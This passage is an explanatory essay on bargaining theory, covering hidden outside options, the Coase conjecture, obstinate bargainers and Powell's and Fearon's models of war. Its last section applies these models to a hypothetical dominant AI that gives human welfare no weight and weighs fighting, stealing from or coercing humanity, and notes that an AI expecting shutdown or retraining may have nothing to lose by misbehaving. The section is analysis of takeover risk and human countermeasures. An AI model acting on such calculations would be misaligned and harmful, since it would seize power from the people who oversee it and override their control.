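An employer can look up the unemployment benefit, but it often has only the worker's word for a rival offer. In the models so far, both sides know what each could get by leaving. When only the worker knows, the worker can exaggerate, and the employer has to decide how much to believe.

### Claims that cost nothing

Suppose a job yields a surplus of 1 and the firm gets nothing without a deal. The worker's fallback is worth either 0.2 or 0.4, and only the worker knows which. Both sides can gain from a deal in either case, so efficiency requires that they always reach one. If claiming a fallback of 0.4 always raised the worker's share from 0.5 to 0.6, a worker with a fallback of 0.2 would claim it too. The firm cannot check the claim, so it has no reason to respond to it.

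Van Damme and Lang (2024) prove a general version of this in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*. In their model, both sides know the value of every possible agreement and know that some agreement is better for both than none, but each side's payoff from disagreement is known only to itself. If the two disagreement payoffs are statistically independent, no arrangement that always leads to an efficient deal can make a side's expected payoff depend on its own disagreement payoff.

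Van Damme and Lang show that correlation between the worker's and the firm's fallbacks does not change this, provided that the two can shift value between them at a constant rate, as with money, and that every combination of fallbacks is possible. Their intuition had been that correlation would matter. If the worker's fallback tends to be good when the firm's is poor, a firm with poor prospects has some reason to believe a worker who claims to have good ones.

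The result follows if we treat the two claims as moves in a game. The deal always divides the whole surplus, so whatever one side gains by its claim, the other loses. Every game of this kind has a value, a share *v* that the worker can expect at least to match by choosing the best claim against the firm's likely claims. The firm can likewise expect at least 1 − *v*. These minimums hold for every worker and every firm, whatever their fallbacks, and they add up to 1, so nobody can expect more. If the two sides cannot shift value between them at a constant rate, the result can fail, but only when the fallbacks are correlated and each side has at least three possible ones.

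The value of a fallback can also depend on its holder's attitude to risk. In one of van Damme and Lang's examples, two people must decide who gets a dollar they cannot split, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. When each knows the other's attitude to risk, the standard solutions give the more cautious person a better chance of winning the dollar, because a guaranteed 25 cents appeals more to someone who dislikes gambling. When these attitudes are private, and both people are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, the coin toss is the only efficient arrangement that treats them alike.

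Van Damme and Lang contrast this with the advice in *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook, that a better alternative to a deal gives a negotiator more power. That advice still makes sense for a worker who can show the firm a signed offer, since the firm then knows what the worker could get. A worker who can only talk about the offer should expect the firm to discount it, just as a state that claims a war would do it little harm should expect its opponent to discount the claim.

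A hidden fallback can help even a worker whose real alternative is poor. Suppose the worker's fallback might be as high as 0.7. An arrangement that always leads to a deal must give at least 0.7 to a worker with that fallback, and also to a worker with a fallback of only 0.2, because the firm cannot tell them apart. A firm may prefer to offer less and lose some workers. De Magistris (2021) studied a buyer who can spend money to find alternatives that the seller cannot observe. If the arrangement gives more weight to the seller's interest and the buyer's costs meet a certain condition, the best arrangement is a single price aimed at a buyer with the worst possible alternative. Some buyers then reject that price.

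An arrangement in which talks sometimes fail can give more to a worker with a better fallback. In the first example, suppose a worker who claims a fallback of 0.2 gets 0.5 for certain, while one who claims 0.4 has a 75% chance of a deal at 0.6 and a 25% chance of no deal. A worker whose fallback is really 0.2 would get 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 by lying, the same as by telling the truth. A worker whose fallback is 0.4 gets 0.55. Van Damme and Lang doubt that people would keep to such an arrangement, because when the talks fail, both sides know they could gain by reopening them. But if they expect to do that, claiming 0.4 again carries no risk, and everyone will claim it.

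### A way out that keeps the price high

Economists often study hidden information with a model in which a seller has one item and doesn't know what it is worth to the buyer. Suppose it is worth nothing to the seller and 20, 60 or 100 to the buyer, with equal probability. Only the seller makes offers, the buyer can accept or wait, and both have a discount factor of 0.9.

If the seller could commit permanently to one price, she would charge 60 and sell two times in three, so she would expect 40. But after a refusal she would want to cut her price, and buyers know this. In equilibrium she starts at 31.6, then asks 24, then 20. A buyer who values the item at 100 accepts the first price because he gains 68.4, the same as waiting for the price of 24 would be worth to him. The seller expects only 23.1. If both sides were more patient, all of her prices would be close to 20, the item's value to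 the lowest-value buyer. This is called the Coase conjecture because the economist Ronald Coase proposed it in 1972.

Now suppose that the buyer can leave at any time for an outside option worth 5. The seller will then never charge less than 15. Any buyer would accept a price slightly above the lowest the seller might ever charge, rather than wait a round to save a few pence. So if her price were below 15, the seller could raise it a little and still sell to everyone.

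A buyer who values the good at 20 can hope for a price of 15 at best in the next round. That would give him 5 a round late, which is worth 4.5 now, so he does better to leave at once with 5. The seller can work this out too, so she concludes that anyone who stays after a refusal values the good at 60 or more, and she will not charge less than 55. A buyer who values it at 60 can then also hope for no more than 5 in the next round, so he will not wait either. Only a buyer who values it at 100 could remain, and the seller would charge him 95, so he gains nothing by waiting.

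Every buyer therefore either buys immediately or leaves, so the seller can treat her first price as final. She charges 55, which sells to two buyers in three and gives her an expected 36.7. A price of 15 would sell to everyone and bring her 15, and a price of 95 would sell to one buyer in three and give her an expected 31.7.

| | No outside option | Outside option of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer worth 20 gets | 0 | 5 |
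| Buyer worth 60 gets | 32.4 | 5 |
| Buyer worth 100 gets | 68.4 | 45 |
| Seller expects | 23.1 | 36.7 |

The option helps only the buyer who has little to gain from the item. Buyers who don't yet know how much they will value the item expect a payoff of 33.6 without the option and 18.3 with it. An option worth only 1 would lead to a price of 59, which is worse for the two higher-value buyers. *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) proves that this is the only equilibrium and that the seller keeps charging the price she would choose if she could commit to it.

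The option matters even if the buyer does not threaten to leave, because it changes what the seller can infer from a refusal. If buyers had no such option, those who refused would mostly have low values, so she would lower her price. When they do have it, the low-value buyers have already left, and she has no reason to lower it.

Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, notes that the argument depends on the seller making all the offers. A buyer who could sometimes make an offer might hope to get more than 5 by staying. He also notes the paradox that if buyers knew their values and could take the option before the talks began, none would start talking, because the lowest-value buyer to turn up would expect no more than the option and would get it later. The option also has to be available from the start. Fanning cites Hwang and Li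 (2017), where the buyer's option arrives at a random time and the seller can see it arrive. The price then falls again, almost to what the lowest-value buyer would pay rather than wait for the option.

Having a way out can also hurt a seller. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a low-value buyer signals that value by responding slowly, and a high-value buyer would lose too much by waiting to do the same. If the seller can end the talks and sell on the open market, the low-value buyer is less able to signal through delay. High-value buyers then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

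### Sellers who cut their prices anyway

Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, tested Board and Pycia's argument with students in Hong Kong. The item's value to the buyer ranged from 50 to 400. In each round the seller named a price, and the buyer could accept it, refuse it or, in two of the three groups, take an outside option of 50 or 60. After each refusal, the game had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for either player, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.8.

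With an option of 50, the theory predicts an opening price of 175 and no refusals. Without an option, the seller should open at about 122 and cut the price to 50 over the next few rounds. She should therefore expect to earn 87.5 when the buyer has the option and 76.2 when he has none.

The experiment reversed this order. Sellers earned an average of 68 when the option was 50 and 59 when it was 60, and significantly more when buyers had no option. Most low-value buyers left at once, as predicted. But more than 15% of buyers refused the price and stayed, and sellers then cut their prices by much more than the theory allows. It made sense for buyers to wait, given those cuts.

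Chang and colleagues also asked sellers, after each refusal, what range of values the buyer might have. A buyer with an outside option of 50 who values the item at less than 62.5 should always leave immediately, because even getting it free in the next round would be worth less than 50 to him now. Yet many sellers reported that a buyer who had stayed might value the item at less than 62.5, so they had missed the inference on which the whole argument rests. Sellers did understand how to set a price. In a separate one-round experiment, they asked on average for the most profitable price, and most buyers accepted whenever they gained by doing so.

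The reversed profits are weaker evidence against the theory than the refusals and price cuts. An option of 50 also lowers the most each buyer will pay by 50, so a seller who could commit to her price would earn 114 without the option and 87.5 with it. Sellers facing buyers without an option charged more than the theory predicts, and to that extent they behaved as if they could commit. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes the comparison less clear, but they wanted to change the option without changing the buyers' values.

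Sellers outside the laboratory may have more practice. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) describes an empirical test that decisively rejects the Coase conjecture. Two explanations remain, Board and Pycia's outside option and the simpler one that sellers can commit not to cut prices. The post's author prefers commitment, while his co-author prefers the outside option.

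### A way out that makes posing unprofitable

A bargainer can also hide whether he is willing to compromise. Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Most bargainers are rational, but a few are obstinate and always demand 0.7, never accepting less. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000 that some rational players will then pose as obstinate ones. If none did, anyone who demanded 0.7 would have to be obstinate, so a rational opponent would settle for 0.3 rather than waste time. A rational player could then get 0.7 by demanding it, which is better than the 0.526 the first proposer gets when both players are known to be rational. Because some players do pose, opponents sometimes hold out in case the demand is a pose, and both sides can lose a lot of time.

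Now suppose that either player can end the talks, and each then gets 1/3. This is more than the 0.3 that an obstinate player offers, so anyone who faces a demand of 0.7 will leave. A rational player who poses as obstinate then gets 1/3 instead of 0.526, so there is no reason to pose, and two rational players agree immediately. The outside option principle implies that the option should change nothing, because a rational responder already gets 0.474 without it. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, prove that outside options can cancel the effect of obstinacy in this way. They reach a similar conclusion when only one party has an option, or when the options become available later.

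The option therefore has to be worth more than what the obstinate player would leave, but it can be worth less than an ordinary deal. An option of 0.25 would not help against a demand of 0.7, because accepting the remaining 0.3 would be better than taking the option. An option of 1/3 would not help against a demand of 0.6 either, since that leaves 0.4, and rational players would still gain by copying that demand.

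In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) tested this with 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen, using the numbers from the example. In some groups they added robots that always demanded 70%, and told the players how many there were. Each player in these groups had a 25% chance of meeting a robot in any game. In some groups either player could also leave, which gave both of them a third of the pie.

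In the groups with robots, 45% of the players' opening demands were for exactly 70% when there was no option, and 13% were when there was one. This is strong evidence for Compte and Jehiel's explanation, because ordinary bargaining theory predicts no change. But in groups without robots, the option made no difference. About 11% of players opened with a demand for more than two-thirds when there was no option, and 10% did when there was one. Heggedal and colleagues think that players pose as obstinate only when they share a belief about what an obstinate person would demand. Few players posed in the groups without robots, so the option could not reduce posing by much.

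The option also reduced delay, with or without robots, but it did not make bargaining more efficient, because players used it too often. Even in games between two humans, the responder left immediately in 16% to 18% of cases. Most had received a greedy demand, but some would have earned more by accepting. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this largely to a dislike of unequal deals. A player who dislikes inequality as much as the worker in the example about Sloof's two markets would value an offer of 0.4 at only 0.3, which is less than the third that each side gets if the player leaves.

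### How much of the principle survives

The outside option principle applies to options that both sides know about. A hidden option can help its holder more than the principle allows, or hurt them, depending partly on who can make offers and whether either side might be obstinate. In Fanning's model, the buyer's value and outside option are both private, the seller names a price, the buyer can name a lower one, and there is a small chance that either side will never give way.

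He finds that when many buyer values are possible and obstinacy is very rare, the seller can make a final offer no higher than the larger of the lowest possible outside option and half the lowest possible value. Suppose values are spread evenly between 20 and 100, and every buyer has an outside option worth 5. The seller's final offer can then be at most 10, while a seller in Board and Pycia's model would charge 47.5. The harm that a small outside option does to buyers therefore largely disappears when they can make counteroffers and might be obstinate.

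Hiding only the option changes less. Suppose the seller knows that the item is worth 1 to the buyer but not the value of his option, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In Fanning's model the seller charges about 0.5. Buyers with an option below 0.5 buy the item and get 0.5, and the others leave and get the value of their option. Buyers would get exactly the same under the principle if the seller could see their options. The seller does worse, because she loses the buyers with better options, whom she would have kept by cutting her price if she could see their options. She expects 0.25 instead of 0.375.

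## What can a party claim if its way out is to fight?

Some bargainers, unlike a worker who leaves for another job, can end talks by trying to take something from the other side. A state can invade, a plaintiff can go to trial, and a party in a coalition government can force an election. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, studied how such options affect a bargain by letting each side in Rubinstein's game of alternating offers impose a settlement at a cost.

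### Who would rather fight

In the model, two sides already share a flow of benefits, such as the revenue from a disputed province. The flow is worth 1 per round, of which the weaker side holds *q* and the stronger side 1 − *q*. They take turns proposing a new division and keep their current shares while they bargain. A side that receives an offer can accept it, refuse it and make a counter-offer in the next round, or fight.

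A fight ends the talks for good. The weaker side wins everything with probability *p*, and the stronger side wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, fighting reduces the weaker side's payoff by *d* and the stronger side's by *s*. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they value an even chance of the whole as highly as a certain half, fighting is worth *p* − *d* to the weaker side and 1 − *p* − *s* to the stronger.

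If neither side could fight, the status quo would work like strike pay for both, and the division would stay at *q* because an agreement would create nothing more to share. Powell also allows for deals that create something new. If two equally patient sides hold 0.2 and 0.6 and a deal would raise the total to 1, each gains 0.1, so the weaker side gets 0.3 without making a threat.

Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it would gain more by imposing a settlement than by taking the deal it would be offered if force were impossible. When a deal adds nothing, the weaker side is dissatisfied if *p* − *d* is greater than *q*, and the stronger side is dissatisfied if 1 − *p* − *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. The two sides cannot both be dissatisfied, because their payoffs from fighting would then add up to more than 1, and they add up to only 1 − *d* − *s*.

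*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996), written for political scientists, extends this proof to sides that dislike risk. The proof requires that fighting is costly and that the two sides agree on *p*. If each side believed it would win seven times in ten at a cost of 0.1, each would expect 0.6 from a fight, and both could be dissatisfied with the same division.

### The deal when both sides know the costs

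Suppose the weaker side holds 0.2, would win a fight with probability 0.4, and would lose 0.1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is worth 0.3 to it, so its threat is credible. In line with the outside option principle, the stronger side offers exactly 0.3, the value of the weaker side's option to fight, and the weaker side accepts. The stronger side prefers this deal because it keeps 0.7, whereas a fight would leave it with 0.5 if it also lost 0.1 by fighting.

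If the stronger side is the dissatisfied one, it gets what fighting is worth to it, 1 − *p* − *s*, which leaves the weaker side with *p* + *s*. If neither side is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten to fight and nothing changes. For risk-neutral sides that already divide everything, a rule derived from Powell's model covers all three cases. The weaker side ends up with *q* if *q* lies between *p* − *d* and *p* + *s*, and otherwise with the nearer end of that range.

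With *p* = 0.4 and both costs at 0.1, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.5. A status quo of 0.35 does not change, one of 0.2 rises to 0.3, and one of 0.7 falls to 0.5 without a fight. The table gives the weaker side's share for these costs and two other pairs.

| Status quo *q* | *d* = 0.1, *s* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.1, *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
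| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The principle can help either side. Suppose the weaker side's share under the status quo is 0.35. The stronger side would probably win a fight, but it would expect only 0.5 from one and already has 0.65, so the weaker side can ignore its threats. If the weaker side's share is instead 0.7, the stronger side has only 0.3 and would gain by fighting. Its threat is then credible, and the weaker side has to give up 0.2.

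When the stronger side's option binds, the weaker side keeps *p* + *s*, whatever its own cost of fighting, *d*. In the bottom row, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.3 does not change its share, while raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.2 lets it keep another 0.1. The weaker side therefore gains by making a fight more costly for its opponent, but not by lowering its own cost. Even a party certain to lose would keep *s*, provided it already held at least that much. The weaker side's own cost matters when it is the dissatisfied one, because a higher *d* then lowers what it can demand.

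Splitting the difference would instead give the weaker side *p* + ½(*s* − *d*), whatever the status quo. This equals 0.4 when both costs are 0.1.

Powell also applies the model to lawsuits. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000, has a 40% chance of winning, and would spend $10,000 on a trial, as would the defendant. The plaintiff expects to gain $30,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose $50,000. Without courts the defendant would pay nothing, so only the plaintiff can be dissatisfied, and the case settles for $30,000. The defendant's legal costs don't raise the settlement. A plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning would expect to lose money at trial, and so gets nothing.

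### When the stronger side can issue an ultimatum

These results depend on when each side can start a fight. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a different situation, in which a coercer makes one demand and war follows automatically if the target refuses. When both sides know the costs, the coercer demands everything except what fighting is worth to the target. With *p* = 0.4 and both costs at 0.1, the weaker side is left with 0.3, whether it started with 0.35 or 0.7. Its own cost now reduces its share, and the coercer's cost does not increase it.

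When the weaker side holds 0.35, the ultimatum works only because the coercer cannot back down. Under Powell's rules the weaker side would refuse, because the stronger side would rather keep its 0.65 than fight for 0.5. Sechser justifies the ultimatum format with cases such as Kennedy's demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but concedes that real negotiations allow counter-offers. His model suits a leader who would lose too much by retreating from a public threat better than one who can drop the demand and carry on as before.

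At 0.7 the threat is credible, but under Powell's rules a side can fight only when answering an offer. If the stronger side demands 0.7 for itself, the weaker side can refuse and offer 0.5, which is all the stronger side could expect from a fight. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, argue that this restriction gives the satisfied side all the bargaining leverage. It even leads a dissatisfied side to ask for less than fighting is worth to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a weaker side that holds 0.2 and proposes first asks for 0.29, although it could get 0.3 by fighting. This shortfall disappears as the sides become more patient.

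They therefore let either side fight in any round, including just after the other has refused its proposal, which has the same effect as letting a worker quit after the firm's refusal. When both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and the dissatisfied side proposes first, the weaker side can end up with any share between 0.3 and 0.5 in equilibrium. A weaker side that starts with 0.7 may keep only 0.3, and one that starts with 0.2 may get as much as 0.5. If neither side is dissatisfied, the status quo still holds.

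Leventoğlu and Tarar think the dissatisfied side is likely to get the best of these deals. If the other side refuses its offer, the dissatisfied side is indifferent between fighting and waiting, and it does best when both sides expect it to fight. This argument is not decisive, because the other side does best when both expect the dissatisfied side to wait, and has just as much reason to hope for that. When the stronger side is dissatisfied, the weaker side can therefore expect to keep at most *p* + *s*, and it gets that much only if the rules or expectations favour it.

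### Why anybody fights

In all of these models the two sides avoid a fight as long as they know each other's costs. Fighting destroys something, so both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever division the war would bring. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers it the central puzzle about war that wars happen anyway. The divisions that both sides prefer to a fight make up the bargaining range, which here runs from *p* − *d* to *p* + *s*. Its width is *d* + *s*, so it exists whenever fighting is costly.

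An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides fail to agree on a deal in this range. Fearon argues that expecting to gain more from war than it would lose is not enough to explain why a state fights. The weaker side that holds 0.2 expects to gain by fighting, but it would gain just as much from a deal at 0.3. Fearon considers two explanations plausible for rational states. In one, each side knows something about its strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate. In the other, a side cannot commit to keeping a deal, for example because its power is growing.

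He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but the winner can compensate the loser in other ways. He also sets aside the case of leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. For such a leader, the cost of fighting could be negative, and the range might not exist.

Powell's hidden-cost model illustrates the first explanation. Suppose each side's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that side knows it. Suppose also that the weaker side holds 0.2 and would win a fight with probability 0.4. It will fight if its cost is lower than 0.4 minus the offer. An offer of 0.4 therefore carries no risk of a fight, an offer of 0.3 carries a 10% risk, and leaving the status quo at 0.2 carries a 20% risk.

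The stronger side has to weigh this risk against what it would give up by offering more. If its own cost of fighting is *c*, its best offer is *p* − (1 − *c*)/2, or *q* if that is higher. A stronger side with a cost of 0.8 offers 0.3. One with a cost below 0.6 offers no improvement on *q* and accepts a 20% risk of a fight. Averaged over the stronger side's possible costs, the chance of a fight is 16%.

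Powell proves that a dissatisfied weaker side never responds to a poor offer by asking for more. It either accepts or fights. Consider the toughest party that might make a counter-offer, the one with the lowest cost of fighting. The stronger side would infer that nobody tougher was still talking, so it would never offer more than fighting is worth to this party. At best, the party would get that amount after another round on a status quo it dislikes, so it does better to fight at once. The same argument then applies to the next toughest party, and so on, so the stronger side is in effect making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Talks collapse here for much the same reason that low-value buyers leave immediately in Board and Pycia's model.

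In this example, the chance of a fight is |*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|² if the gap between *p* and *q* is no more than one half, and one quarter if it is larger. With *p* = 0.4, the risk is zero at a status quo of 0.4, about 5% at 0.35, and 21% at 0.7. More generally, nobody fights if the gap is smaller than the lowest cost of fighting that either side might have. The risk is therefore lowest when the status quo matches what fighting would bring.

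Powell notes that this contradicts both sides of a long debate in international relations over whether peace is safest when power is evenly balanced or when one state is clearly dominant. In his model, an even balance is safe if the two states hold about equal shares, and dominance is safe if the dominant state already holds nearly everything.

Researchers who tested the two views had found support for each, and some had found no relation. Powell suggests they got conflicting results partly because they did not account for the status quo. This is plausible, but he admits he has no good way to measure how much a state values what it already has, so his prediction is hard to test. It also does not always hold. A larger gap never lowers the risk of war if both sides are risk-neutral, but Powell gives a counterexample with risk-averse sides in unequal positions.

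### Demands that replace the status quo

In Fearon's model, by contrast, one state makes a single demand and the other must accept it or fight. The demand is a military *fait accompli*, such as seizing a strip of land, which becomes the new status quo unless the other state goes to war to reverse it. Powell describes an earlier analysis of this kind in which Fearon found that the balance of power has no effect on the probability of war.

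The old status quo then no longer limits what the proposer can take. With the same hidden costs as before, a proposer whose own cost is *c* chooses a demand that carries a (1 − *c*)/2 risk of fighting, unless it is already demanding everything. The average risk is 25%. A more powerful proposer demands more, but the other side has less to gain by fighting, so the risk stays the same. Fearon points out in a note that Powell's model, unlike his own, requires both sides to agree before the status quo changes. Fearon's model fits a dispute over an island that one navy can simply occupy, while Powell's fits a dispute over a border that only a treaty can move.

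In Sechser's model, the coercer doesn't know which of two types of target it faces. Suppose again that *p* = 0.4 and the stronger side's cost is 0.1, but the weaker side's cost is either 0.05 or 0.15. Fighting is worth 0.35 to the tougher type and 0.25 to the other. The stronger side can leave the weaker side with 0.35 and be sure of peace, or leave it with 0.25 and risk a war. It does better to take the risk if the chance of facing the tougher type is below 40%. If its own cost falls to 0.05, that threshold rises to 50%. Sechser concludes that greater military power can make threats more likely to fail, because a state with lower costs of war demands more.

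He also shows why a target might resist a demand that it would accept if it expected no others. Accepting a harsh demand reveals that the target's costs are high, so it can expect another. In the example, the high-cost type would accept 0.25 in a single dispute, but if it expects a second one that matters half as much, it will fight unless it gets at least 0.30.

Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's negotiations with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted bases and territory to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and did not think the Finns would dare to resist. His negotiators pointed at a map and kept asking whether Finland might give up a particular island, but the Finns saw that they were trying to find out how much Finland would concede, and would not tell them. The Finnish government refused Stalin's terms and the Soviet army invaded. After more than three months of fighting, Finland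 gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died. Both sides would have done better to agree on the final border beforehand.

### Delay instead of war

States often exchange several offers before they settle, but a dissatisfied side and its opponent never do so in Powell's hidden-cost model. Leventoğlu and Tarar cite the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded the whole French Congo. Germany accepted much less after a series of offers and counter-offers, and nobody fought.

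Their change to the rules, which lets either side fight in any round, can produce this outcome even when costs are hidden. Take the two types from the previous example and suppose the weaker side holds 0.2. Under Powell's rules, the tougher type can never get more than 0.35 by waiting, so it fights if the stronger side offers only 0.25. If the weaker side can fight after its own proposal is refused, it may get 0.5 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47, which is more than the 0.35 from fighting now. Both types therefore refuse a low offer without fighting and make a counter-offer, which the stronger side accepts.

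If the stronger side is at least as patient, it offers 0.47 at the start and there is no delay. If it is less patient, it makes a lower offer that it knows the weaker side will refuse, keeps the old division for one more round, and then concedes 0.5. There is no risk of war in either case. These results hold only if the weaker side's discount factor is at least 0.5. Below that, even the best deal the tougher type could get in the next round is worth less than fighting now.

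War can still occur when the weaker side is patient, because there is also an equilibrium in which the tougher type fights after a low offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar find this equilibrium less convincing when the weaker side is very patient. It exists only if the tougher type expects a later deal to bring it no more than fighting would. If the tougher type expected even slightly more and were patient enough, it would wait. This is a good reason to expect fewer wars than Powell's model predicts, but it does not show that hidden costs are harmless. Their formal results cover a case in which only one side's cost is hidden and has two possible values, and they argue informally that the same should hold when both costs are hidden.

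On their account, hidden costs are most dangerous when something makes the dissatisfied side impatient. Its leader may expect to lose office soon, messages may take weeks to arrive, or the other side may be mobilizing its army during the talks.

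## What would fighting, leaving or withholding work gain humans against a dominant AI?

Under Powell's rules, a weaker side facing a dissatisfied opponent keeps a share equal to its chance of winning a fight plus whatever the opponent would lose by fighting. Suppose the weaker side is humanity and the opponent is a dominant AI, meaning a hypothetical AI system or group of systems that would almost surely win a fight with humanity with few losses. Suppose also that the AI has its own goals and gives human welfare no weight.

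### What a fight is worth

Suppose humans would win a fight with probability 0.02, and fighting would cost the AI 0.01 of the pie. Fighting is worth 1 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.97 to the AI. If humans start with 0.8, the AI has only 0.2, so its threat to fight is credible and humans can keep at most 0.03. They would end up with the same share if they had started with 0.5 or 0.99.

Humans are guaranteed the full 0.03 only if the AI has to hear an offer before it can fight. Otherwise, the AI may have to leave them only what fighting is worth to them, which is nothing if they have a 2% chance of winning and would suffer heavy losses.

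Under Powell's rules, humans gain as much by raising the AI's cost of fighting as by improving their own odds. If a fight would cost the AI 0.15, humans could keep 0.17. To keep that much while the AI's cost stayed at 0.01, they would need a 16% chance of winning. Raising the AI's cost is probably easier than improving their odds. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein mention two ways to do so in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A side facing defeat can destroy its own resources, as retreating armies have burned their crops. It could also build a "dead hand", a system that destroys things the AI values if the AI takes over.

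If the AI would take everything, defeated humans would lose nothing by burning what they had. But if it would leave the survivors 0.01, they would rather keep that, so the AI could ignore their threat. A dead hand makes the threat credible by carrying it out automatically. The AI might still disable the system before the fight, much as Germany destroyed France's ability to hurt it in 1940, and its loss from fighting would then fall back to 0.01. The damage also raises humans' share only if it falls on something the AI wants, such as power stations or chip factories.

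A small share could still be a large amount. If an AI economy made the pie a hundred times larger, 0.03 of it would be three times today's pie. But an AI that could do this would probably also be better at fighting. If humans' chance of winning and the AI's cost of fighting both fell to 0.001, humans would keep 0.002 of the larger pie, which is a fifth of today's.

What humans can claim also depends on whether the AI could produce economic growth without them. Suppose today's pie has size 1, humans hold 0.8 of it and the AI holds 0.2, and an agreement would raise the total to 100. If the growth needs willing human workers, an AI that won a fight would get only today's pie, so fighting is worth 0.97 to it. If force were impossible, two equally patient sides would split the gain of 99 equally, and the AI would end up with 49.7. It would not give that up for 0.97, so by the outside option principle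 its ability to win does not change the split, and humans get 50.3. If the AI could produce the same growth alone after winning, fighting would be worth 97 to it, and humans would keep at most 3.

### Does the model apply to something that strong?

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Fearon's account of war to argue that there is a significant chance of war between AIs and humans. But he limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He writes that models of strategic conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows.

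Goldstein assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of the pie. If humans would win with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to them and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the AI. The bargaining range for the human share therefore runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which must be a slip. With even odds and a war that destroys 20% of the pie, both ends would be 0.4, leaving nothing to bargain over. With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.01, the corrected upper end is 0.0298, almost the same as the 0.03 from Powell's model.

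The formula still gives an answer for a very strong AI. As *p* and *d* shrink towards zero, so does the most that humans can keep. The argument for limiting the formula to weaker AIs is that factors outside the model matter more than those in it when *p* and *d* are that small. For example, negotiating with people and checking that they comply takes effort. If this reduced the AI's payoff by 0.02, it would concede at most 0.01 instead of 0.03. If it reduced the payoff by 0.04, the AI would rather fight even if humans offered it the whole pie.

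There are also reasons to doubt the limit. Humans, unlike ants, can propose terms and make promises. Even a much more powerful AI could suffer heavy losses in winning. Goldstein himself observes that AI data centres may stand inside human cities, so a war could destroy much of what the AI wanted to keep. According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI could ignore such losses only if it had weapons that used up almost nothing, killed people without damaging resources, and acted too fast for anyone to destroy those resources in response. An AI could be nearly certain to win long before it had such weapons. It therefore seems better to stop using the model at the point where the AI would lose more by arranging a deal than by fighting, and that point could be far above human-level power.

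In this model, humans could lose even the 0.03 by overestimating their chances of winning. Suppose they have a 2% chance, which the AI estimates correctly, but they believe it is 50% and expect fighting to cost them 0.2. They will refuse anything below 0.3, the AI will offer at most 0.03, and the two will fight. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and biological weapons may not work on machines. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile and that humans would certainly win. With these numbers, humans who underestimate their chances lose at most 0.03 of the pie by giving in too easily, while those who overestimate them and fight also lose whatever the fight destroys, which may include their lives.

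### Punishing an AI that steals

A dominant AI may have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to human military strength. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by the University of Mississippi economist Thompson, considers a superintelligent AI that wants zinc owned by humans and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, each worse for humans than the last.

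In the first case, governments are still strong enough to punish the AI. The AI would most like to steal zinc and get away with it, but would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. After a theft, humans will punish the AI only if doing so leaves them better off than accepting the loss. If accepting the loss would leave them 5 worse off and punishing the AI would leave them 3 worse off, they will punish it, and an AI that expects this buys the zinc. If punishing it would leave them 8 worse off, they will accept the loss, and the AI steals. The same test applies to a worker who threatens to quit for a worse job.

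This case does not cover a dominant AI, which could evade or undo any sanction. Sanctions may also fail against weaker AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that expects people to shut it down or retrain it anyway has nothing more to lose by misbehaving. They want the law to let AIs own property and make contracts, partly so that courts would have something to take from an AI that broke the rules.

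### Fleeing to a rival

In the second case, sanctions are useless, but other equally strong AIs control areas nearby, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can steal everything, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. Thompson assumes that people flee for good if it ever steals everything.

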